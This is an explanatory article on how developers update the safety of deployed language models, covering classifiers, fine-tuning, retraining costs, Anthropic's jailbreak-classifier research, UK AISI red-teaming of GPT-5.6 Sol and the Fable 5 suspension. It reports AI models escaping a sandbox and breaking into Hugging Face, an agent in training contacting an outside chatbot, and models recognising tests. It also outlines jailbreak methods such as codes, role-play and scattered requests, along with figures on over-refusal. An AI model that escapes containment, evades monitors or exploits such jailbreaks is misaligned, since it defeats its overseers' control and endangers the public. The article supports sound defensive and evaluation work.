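# Why and how the safety of deployed language models is updated in successive steps

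## What can be changed in a deployed model, and why one fix is not enough

A deployed language model is a language model that people outside its developer can use, together with the prompts, filters and product rules around it. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the other companies that run such models keep changing how safely they behave long after each release. Some of these changes take minutes and do not alter the model itself, while others take months of training. A developer may act because someone found a way around a safeguard, a regulator demanded a change, a person asked the company to remove their data, or an earlier change had a bad side effect.

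In ordinary software, a programmer can find the faulty line and rewrite it. When a language model makes a mistake, its developers do not know which of its billions of parameters to adjust, as Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford, explained in an interview published by the university's institute for human-centred AI, *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023). Most safety updates therefore either work around the model or train it further, and developers cannot be certain what else the training will change.

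### Training and serving a model

Training starts with one very large run on text. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. The numbers that the network learns are its weights, or parameters. If θ stands for all the weights together, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

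L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here p_θ is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves all the weights a small step towards a lower loss. What the model learns tends to end up spread over many weights, which is why Mitchell's difficulty arises.

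In post-training, which comes next, the model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The developer trains it on example conversations, then on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other, and often by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. A developer can fine-tune an existing model at any time, including after release, by training it further on a smaller, targeted set of examples.

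To serve the model, the developer copies the finished weights onto servers. The product places a system prompt, a block of instructions that the user usually does not see, before the user's message. A safety classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, may check the request before the main model starts to write, and may check the answer too. If the classifier flags either one, the product can refuse or send the request to a less capable model (fallback). Conversations do not change the weights, which stay the same until the developer replaces them.

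### The parts that a developer can change

The table lists the changes from quickest to slowest. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large developer, and testing a change can take longer than making it.

| Part | Who can change it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Product rules | The company that runs the product; in part its business customers and users | Minutes to days |
| System prompt | The developer; firms that build on the model write their own | Minutes to days |
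| Safety classifier | The developer, or whoever runs the model | Hours for a new threshold, days to weeks for new training |
| Adapter | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights | Hours to days |
| Fine-tuned weights | The developer, or anyone who holds the weights | Days to weeks |
| Full retraining | In practice only the developer | Months |

Product rules determine who may use the model, with which tools and on which files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs commands on the user's own computer, and OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the permission profiles with which users and companies limit those commands. One built-in profile lets Codex write inside the project folder but switches off its network access, which blocks uploads of private data but also legitimate downloads. Even with this profile, the agent could plant malicious code in a locally installed package, which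 the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox. The most drastic product change is to take a model out of service, as happened for a time in 2026 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

A new system prompt needs no training and can take effect with the next conversation. But the prompt is only text. The model reads it alongside the rest of the conversation, including anything an attacker has written, and may not follow it.

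A classifier gives firmer control because it can block an answer whatever the main model writes. The developer can adjust its blocking threshold or train it on examples of a new attack. Some recent classifiers read the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI's running list of its safety research, *Safety Systems*, includes work on training these "activation classifiers", alongside a revised specification of intended behaviour and new protections for teenagers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses activation classifiers, backed by automated investigators, to inspect every token that its monitored models produce, and the system adds an estimated 20% to the computing that it monitors. An activation classifier depends on the internals of one model, so the developer has to check it again after any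 change to the weights.

Adapters and fine-tuning change the model's own behaviour. An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters added to the original weights, which stay fixed. LoRA, the common kind, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A of width 8 together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The developer can remove the adapter if it causes problems, and researchers have trained even smaller safety patches that take less compute to train. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, which allows more change but makes the side effects harder to predict. Full retraining starts again from random weights and is the only change that removes the influence of a piece of training data with certainty.

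All this assumes that the developer runs the model. If the developer has published the weights for download, whoever runs a copy controls its prompts and classifiers, and a repaired version reaches only the people who install it.

A repair often changes several parts of a system at once. One recent example is OpenAI's response to adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's outputs without permission. OpenAI worries that the copy may acquire dangerous skills without the safeguards. *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the company combined model training, classifiers and rules at the programming interface. OpenAI then tested whether attackers could extract the model's hidden reasoning using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards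 and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and because both the model and its safeguards had changed, the figures cannot show how much each change contributed.

### Why updates keep coming

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) is an early description of repeated safety training, applied to Microsoft's Phi-3 family of small models. Microsoft's engineers assembled safety examples, trained the models on them, ran automated evaluations, and passed the best candidates to an independent red team, which attacked them to find weaknesses. The engineers then used those weaknesses to choose the next round of examples. They repeated this "break-fix" cycle several times before release because a single fine-tuning job dealt with far fewer risks. On prompts from the red team, the finished models produced on average 75% less harmful content than versions without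 the safety training. That figure may somewhat overstate the benefit, since the red team's findings had also guided the training.

After release, anyone can attack the live system as often as its owner allows and share whatever works. Even a very good safeguard can fail under repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). Microsoft's red team modelled a beginner who asks outright for harmful content and an "intermediate" adversary who uses public jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A determined expert with weeks to spare is harder to defend against than either.

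Testing cannot catch every failure, because tests cover only a sample of what people will type. Phi-3.5-MoE, which supports more languages than its predecessors, usually refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But by using role-play over several turns, the red team could still get it to produce hate speech, fake news, and sexual and violent content in all four languages. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説*, a Japanese report on OpenAI's methods, gives this as one reason why even a broad set of tests does not settle how a model will behave in real use.

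Legal duties also continue after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its formal response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic and "systemic" risks. When the model, the safeguards or the known dangers change, the company needs to review both the framework and the practices it describes.

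European data protection law gives people a right to ask for the erasure of their personal data, some of which a model may have learned in training. These requests arrive one at a time, and a developer that retrained the model after each one would never finish, because new requests would come in during each run. The developer can instead filter the model's answers or attempt unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set. Either method still has to handle new requests as they arrive.

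One fix can also undo another. MEND, a method built by Mitchell's group, uses a compact version of the gradient to work out which weights to change to correct one fact. When the researchers packed many such edits into one model, the edits began to conflict. The group's other approach, SERAC, left the weights alone and kept corrections in an external list that could override the model's answer. Mitchell expected 10,000 separate entries to interfere with each other much less there. He also expected that a developer might occasionally train a fresh copy of the model to imitate the model and its list together, then start a new list. His examples were mostly facts, such as the name of a prime minister, so they are only indirect evidence about safety behaviour. Further training can also undo earlier fixes through catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses behaviour it learned earlier when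 it is trained on something new.

A fix can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Microsoft gave its models 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from a public test set. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%. Across the models compared, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. But Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts, slightly more than Phi-3-medium, and only 2.4% of the harmless ones. HeadTopics reports that OpenAI turns failures it can reproduce into permanent tests and runs them on later models to catch regressions, which are behaviours that were acceptable before an update and are worse after it.

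### What full retraining costs

Retraining from the start would deal with some of these problems at once. The obstacle is the bill. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, puts the training of Grok 4, released by xAI in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. In mid-2026 it was still the largest known training run. Epoch AI also publishes a formula for turning operations into dollars:

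cost = operations ÷ (peak speed per GPU × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

This estimate uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for each GPU, the type of chip that does the training. Utilisation is the share of that peak a real run achieves. If utilisation is 40% and each GPU costs $2 per hour, 5 × 10^26 operations would take 5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600), or about 351 million GPU-hours, and cost about $700 million.

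Epoch AI's direct estimate for Grok 4 is lower, at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and a cost of $490 million, with rental prices of $1.90 to $2.20 per hour. Those hours correspond to a utilisation of 57% in the formula above. A second calculation, based on electricity and the purchase price of the hardware, also gave $490 million. Both calculations use the same estimate of the run's size, which draws on xAI's often vague public statements, so their agreement is little evidence that the size is right. The evidence can't narrow the cost much beyond a range of $490 million to $700 million. The run would take between 102 and 146 days on 100,000 chips working day and night.

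Grok 4 is an extreme case. Epoch AI cites comments from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Such figures cover only the final run and leave out experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at about $9 billion in 2025. But a developer that repeated a known recipe with some data removed could skip most of the experiments, so the cost of the final run is a fair measure of what retraining would add.

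The new model then needs testing, since results from the old one cannot be assumed to apply. OpenAI warns that the evidence for trusting one generation of models may be insufficient for the next, according to another Japanese report, HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*. A pilot scheme of November 2026, in which OpenAI let in four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), gives a rough idea of the scale. Their tasks, listed in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, range from examining whether models could covertly work against their developer to looking for gaps in OpenAI's own evaluations. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If all four sent teams of that size, at an assumed $400,000 per person per year, the labour would cost $3.2 million, less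 than 1% of the computing cost. This estimate excludes OpenAI's own staff and the computing for automated tests.

Delay costs more, since 100,000 idle chips at $2 per hour each come to $67 million over two weeks. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for that long in the summer of 2026. A company would find other work for some of the chips, so $67 million is an upper figure. Including it brings the total for a model of Grok 4's size to roughly $560 million to $770 million. The checks are also becoming more demanding. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

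Full retraining costs too much to use for closing one loophole, so developers save it for new generations of models and make smaller changes in between. These smaller changes have become more frequent. When OpenAI revised its rules for severe risks in April 2025, it said that it could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and that its testing had to keep up.

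### Layers of safeguards

Since every part of the system can fail, developers use several safeguards so that one can stop what another misses (defence in depth). How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

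Real systems fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, and even a small overlap lets many more attacks through. Suppose that 2% of attacks use a trick that defeats all three safeguards, and that each safeguard independently misses 8.2% of the remaining attacks, which keeps its overall miss rate at about 10%. About 2.05% of attacks now get through, roughly twenty times the 0.1% expected under full independence. A fourth safeguard with the same miss rate, also defeated by the trick, would lower the figure only to 2.00%. At that point the developer gains far more by finding and fixing the shared weakness than by adding another safeguard.

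Layering safeguards also blocks more harmless requests. If each of the three wrongly blocks 1% of them, again independently, together they block 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. With ten million harmless requests a day, that makes almost 300,000 false positives, compared with 100,000 for a single safeguard. Together, safeguards that judge requests in very different ways let fewer attacks through, but for the same reason they tend to block more innocent users.

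OpenAI set out its own version on 18 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The four layers, as listed in a Japanese newspaper report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), are:

- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developer intends;
- security and sandboxing, which limit the files, tools and networks that it can reach;
- safeguards that judge requests and actions and block the dangerous ones;
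- monitoring, with people and automated systems ready to step in.

How much OpenAI relies on each safety layer changes over a model's life. During training, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet count on the model's alignment. When employees start using the model for real work, the model can access the internet, internal messages and source code, and the company relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, the company adds after-the-fact investigations.

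Two incidents in 2026 tested the scheme, both before the models concerned had reached the public. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone should not be relied on to contain highly capable models. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the handling of internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This time a second layer, the monitoring system, detected what the first had let through, but too late to prevent the contact. 日本時事新聞 reports that detection took less than 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at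 two independent layers.

Independence is hardest to achieve between alignment and monitoring. OpenAI notes that a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. A model that had learned to hide such intentions could pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors for the same reason, so the multiplication above would not hold. Investigations after release draw on different evidence. OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across many accounts, so they can find patterns in requests that a classifier had marked as harmless one at a time.

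## Jailbreak classifiers at Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Between November 2024 and January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators published three successive designs for classifiers that stop jailbreaks. Each time, they left the main model unchanged and changed the filter around it. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work across a class of harmful requests. Someone without scientific training who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon would need correct answers to a long series of questions, so a trick that worked on only one would be of little use. A universal jailbreak would in effect give that person a model with no safeguards.

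### Retraining a filter after a few attacks

By 2024, even strong published defences sometimes failed within hours of their release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly retrain the filter after seeing a few, rather than try to build one that resists every attack. This assumes that developers can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, when there is time for slow checks, even if nothing blocked the answer as the model wrote it.

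The researchers tested the idea on six known attack strategies, such as leading a conversation step by step towards a forbidden topic or writing the request in code. They ran the attacks against GPT-4o and two small open models, each behind Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta. The defender saw one or a few successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then summarised how each example worked and applied the same trick to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.

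The group compared five defences that used these variants. The first searched prompts for telltale text patterns, and the second ran a simple statistical classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The third added similar attacks to the filter's instructions as examples. The fourth added protective text to the user's prompt, and the fifth fine-tuned the filter on the variants and harmless prompts.

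Fine-tuning worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for new attacks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for unseen, altered versions. Pattern matching also did well on familiar attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more than fine-tuning's on altered ones. Fine-tuning without the generated variants left an average attack success rate of 12% across familiar and altered attacks, compared with about 1.3% when the full set was used.

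Refusals of harmless prompts barely rose, partly because the researchers set the blocking threshold to keep them level. They measured refusals on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The retrained filter's training data included WildChat prompts and the original's probably did not, so the test may have understated the rise in refusals.

The altered attacks were also a fairly easy test. They came from the same six strategies, and the researchers wrote them in advance, whereas a real attacker can probe the updated filter and adapt. The method also improves the defence only after an attack has succeeded, which is too late if a single answer can cause a disaster. Peng and colleagues thought it suited cases in which an attacker needs many exchanges to do serious damage.

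### Training a filter from written rules

Two months later, Anthropic described a filter that does not need to wait for real attacks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content that the filter should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes acquiring or purifying restricted substances. The researchers then built the training data in these steps:

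1. They had a language model without refusal training write questions covering every category on both lists.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Software translated and rephrased the examples, varied the system prompts and rewrote some examples in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that had read descriptions of known jailbreaks invented further attacks, including very long prompts and conversations over several turns.
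5. The researchers added a pool of ordinary, harmless questions and answers from contractors, to limit false positives.

Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers. It was also trained to block prompts that set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier doesn't see the prompt and so would not have the key to the code. The output classifier reads only the answer and estimates after every token whether it is harmful, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Without these running estimates, the service would have to hold back each answer until the model had finished it.

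Judging an unfinished answer is harder than judging a whole one, because the training labels apply only to complete answers. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises this loss:

L = λ · L_next + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

Here p_k is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. L_BCE is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps preserve the classifier's ability to process text, and λ sets its weight. The service stops the answer as soon as an estimate passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.6 and successive estimates of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.71, it stops at the third token. The classifier performed better when the researchers trained it on the highest estimate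 so far, which matches this stopping rule.

The written rules make the filter easier to update. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the lists, generates new examples and retrains the filter. Anthropic's prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within the same project, the researchers then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons and trained smaller classifiers on it.

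### Testing the first version

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 183 active participants together spent over 3,000 hours trying. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. When the graders required roughly the same detail as an unprotected model, the best participant got six answers. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power for a public product.

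The smaller classifiers were meant to fix that. Anthropic generated 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, some designed specifically to get past classifiers, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Because the prompts were synthetic, these figures do not show how often real attackers would succeed. Even at 4.4%, someone who kept trying would eventually get an answer to one question, but that is much less than a universal jailbreak would give them.

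The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic described the rise in refusals as not statistically significant, but it tested only 5,000 conversations, where a rise of that size amounts to 19 more refusals. The sample was too small to measure the increase precisely, and a company with millions of users would notice a real increase of that size.

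Anthropic then opened a version of the system to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one that it judged borderline. The four disguised requests or answers with codes and harmless words, set up role-play, and hid instructions in the material that the model read. Anthropic paid them a total of $55,000.

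In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining their attacks. On a live service, the company could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and then updated them, much as Peng and colleagues had proposed.

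### Judging the question and answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for questions and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers exploited it. Some scattered a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and had the model put it together, so the input classifier detected nothing suspicious. Others asked for the answer in disguised language, which the output classifier could not interpret because it did not have access to the question.

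These tricks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get poor instructions, but the gap between the two attack scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the question as the answer is being written. The existing input classifier could do this without special training. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it obtained more than five of eight forbidden answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red teamers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, roughly half as many per attempt.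 With so few successes, the difference could easily be luck, since a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four if the two defences were equally strong.

The exchange classifier also used 50% more computing than the old pair because a larger model now processed every answer. To reduce this, Anthropic put a model about a third of the size in front of it. The smaller model screened all the traffic and passed suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to the stronger classifier for a decision. It could raise many false alarms because each one led only to another check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this two-stage arrangement cut the computing to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier had used. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining computing because it processed all the traffic.

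### Reading the model's internal activity

To remove most of that remaining cost, Anthropic used numbers that the main model already computes. As the model processes each token, it produces a long list of activations, the intermediate values inside its network. A linear probe gives each activation a weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(W · a_t + b)

Here a_t holds the activations at token t, W and b are learned numbers, and σ maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

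Training the probe raised the problem of unfinished answers again. Suppose that two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns dangerous later. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers therefore gave the tokens that looked most harmful to the probe far more weight in the loss. With z_t as the probe's score at token t before σ is applied, averaged over the last 16 tokens, the weight is:

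w_t = exp(z_t / τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_s / τ), summed over all the scored tokens s

With τ set to 1, as in these experiments, a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. But a confident alarm in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty, which matters because one alarm can cut off the rest of an answer. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents a single odd word from triggering an alarm.

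The probe alone did nearly as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because the probe and the classifier had fewer mistakes in common. The researchers chose the weights for the combination using the same attacks they tested it on, which slightly inflates its results, but equal weights did almost as well.

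In the production version, the probe monitors every exchange on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The table compares the four designs, using figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Design | Computing (old pair = 100) | High-risk attacks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
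|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with a separate classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The newest system's clearest gain is that it uses less computing. If the old pair of classifiers added about 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as in 2025, the newest system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic had changed both the classifiers and the models they protect.

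The evidence on security is weaker. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the newest system, red teamers found one high-risk attack, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak. Across the three newer designs, they found 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts. If these designs were no stronger than the old pair, a result at least this good would occur about one time in twenty. So some improvement is likely, but one successful attack is too little data to rank the newest design above the other two. The prizes, questions and protected models also changed between rounds.

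Paid red teaming can miss attacks too. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade. Expert red teamers outside the programme found some, but needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What a false positive rate means at scale

Small differences in refusal rates matter because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. On a service that receives 100 million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.38% blocks 380,000 of them, while a rate of 0.05% blocks 50,000.

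However, not all of that improvement came from the 2026 redesign. When Anthropic measured the old pair again for the later paper, the pair refused 0.073% of real traffic, or 73,000 requests in this example. The newest system refuses fewer requests than that. It refuses more than the exchange classifier or the cascade, but needs about an eighth of the cascade's computing. The 0.05% also counts any requests that were rightly flagged, so the share of harmless requests blocked is somewhat lower.

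Even at this low rate, most blocks can be mistakes. Suppose the same service also receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day and blocks 95% of them. It then blocks 9,500 dangerous requests and 50,000 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks are mistakes. The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so the filter probably blocks harmless requests from chemists and biologists much more often than average.

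### The UK institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol

By mid-2026, OpenAI was using a similar arrangement to protect Sol, the largest model in its GPT-5.6 family. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the system pauses an answer when an activation classifier flags it, and a separate check then determines whether to block it. A second system looks for messages about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a reasoning model, which applies OpenAI's detailed rules. On deliberately difficult test cases, this system caught 94.8% of the biological material it should have flagged and 80.6% of the cybersecurity material.

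OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak, the model solved 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks while the safeguards were on, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. With blocking switched off, it solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skills, unlike the disguises that Anthropic had studied.

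The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, then attacked the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks in which the model acted as an agent, including finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. They too appeared to preserve the model's scores on public hacking tests.

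OpenAI gave AISI the exact wording of the rules, the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Ordinary attackers lack this help, so they would take longer to get through. AISI's speed also doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's red teamers worked on weapons questions and didn't have this kind of access. But AISI had also jailbroken the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for it. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. In February 2026, AISI had also introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

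OpenAI replied that it had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks AISI reported and would continue testing with the institute. OpenAI also runs automated attacks continuously and keeps a team ready to respond to new ones. AISI nevertheless expected more red teaming to find similar jailbreaks. Blocking an attack does not guarantee protection against its variants. The retrained filters in the 2024 experiments likewise did worse on altered attacks than on familiar ones.

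OpenAI had already set the safeguards cautiously. Sol's cybersecurity protections blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate users. It let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model and offered verified security researchers wider access. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI kept the same safeguards when it released new versions of Sol and a smaller model, Luna, in August.

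## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It offered one model in two versions. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had new classifiers, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Three days later, Anthropic switched off both versions because of a US government order. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter classifier, and over the next two months Anthropic relaxed some of its rules.

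### The safeguards at release

The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic also worried about its skill in biology. In the month before release, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. The new classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier flagged a request, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and notified the user.

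At launch, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards on average. The rate varied widely between users because Anthropic had chosen to send most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. A biologist would see this fallback constantly, while a novelist might never see it.

Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were probably harmless, and it called this band of requests the "safety margin". A simple calculation shows why a developer might want one. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less damage on average when:

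p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B ÷ (B + H)

If H is 999 times B, the threshold is 0.1%. The developer should then block a request with a 0.2% chance of being harmful, although 499 out of 500 such requests are harmless. A more capable model raises H, which lowers the threshold and widens the margin. The fallback also favours a wider margin, because a wrongly blocked user still gets an answer, which lowers B. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

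A wide margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), distinguished two kinds that are less serious than a universal jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifier should have blocked, but the request lies in the safety margin or just beyond it and is unlikely to be dangerous.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.

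Anthropic reported that participants in a bug bounty searched for universal jailbreaks for over 1,000 hours before the release and found none. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

The UK AI Security Institute got further, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's model card as showing that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic still maintained on 12 June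 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It had defined one as a method that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards, and the claim probably depends on reading that definition strictly.

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed and wanted to be able to investigate them, so it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

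### The export control order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order restricting both versions of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving access to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users but kept its other models available. According to CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

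The order did not explain the security concern in any detail, and the fullest public account of the government's reasons is second-hand. CNAS reports that officials had learned that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently getting it to produce information useful for cyberattacks. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". The Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and take the model offline. It is unclear how long the company had to do so.

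Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reported that the prompt was just "fix this code". A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an ordinary request for repairs can also produce a list of vulnerabilities.

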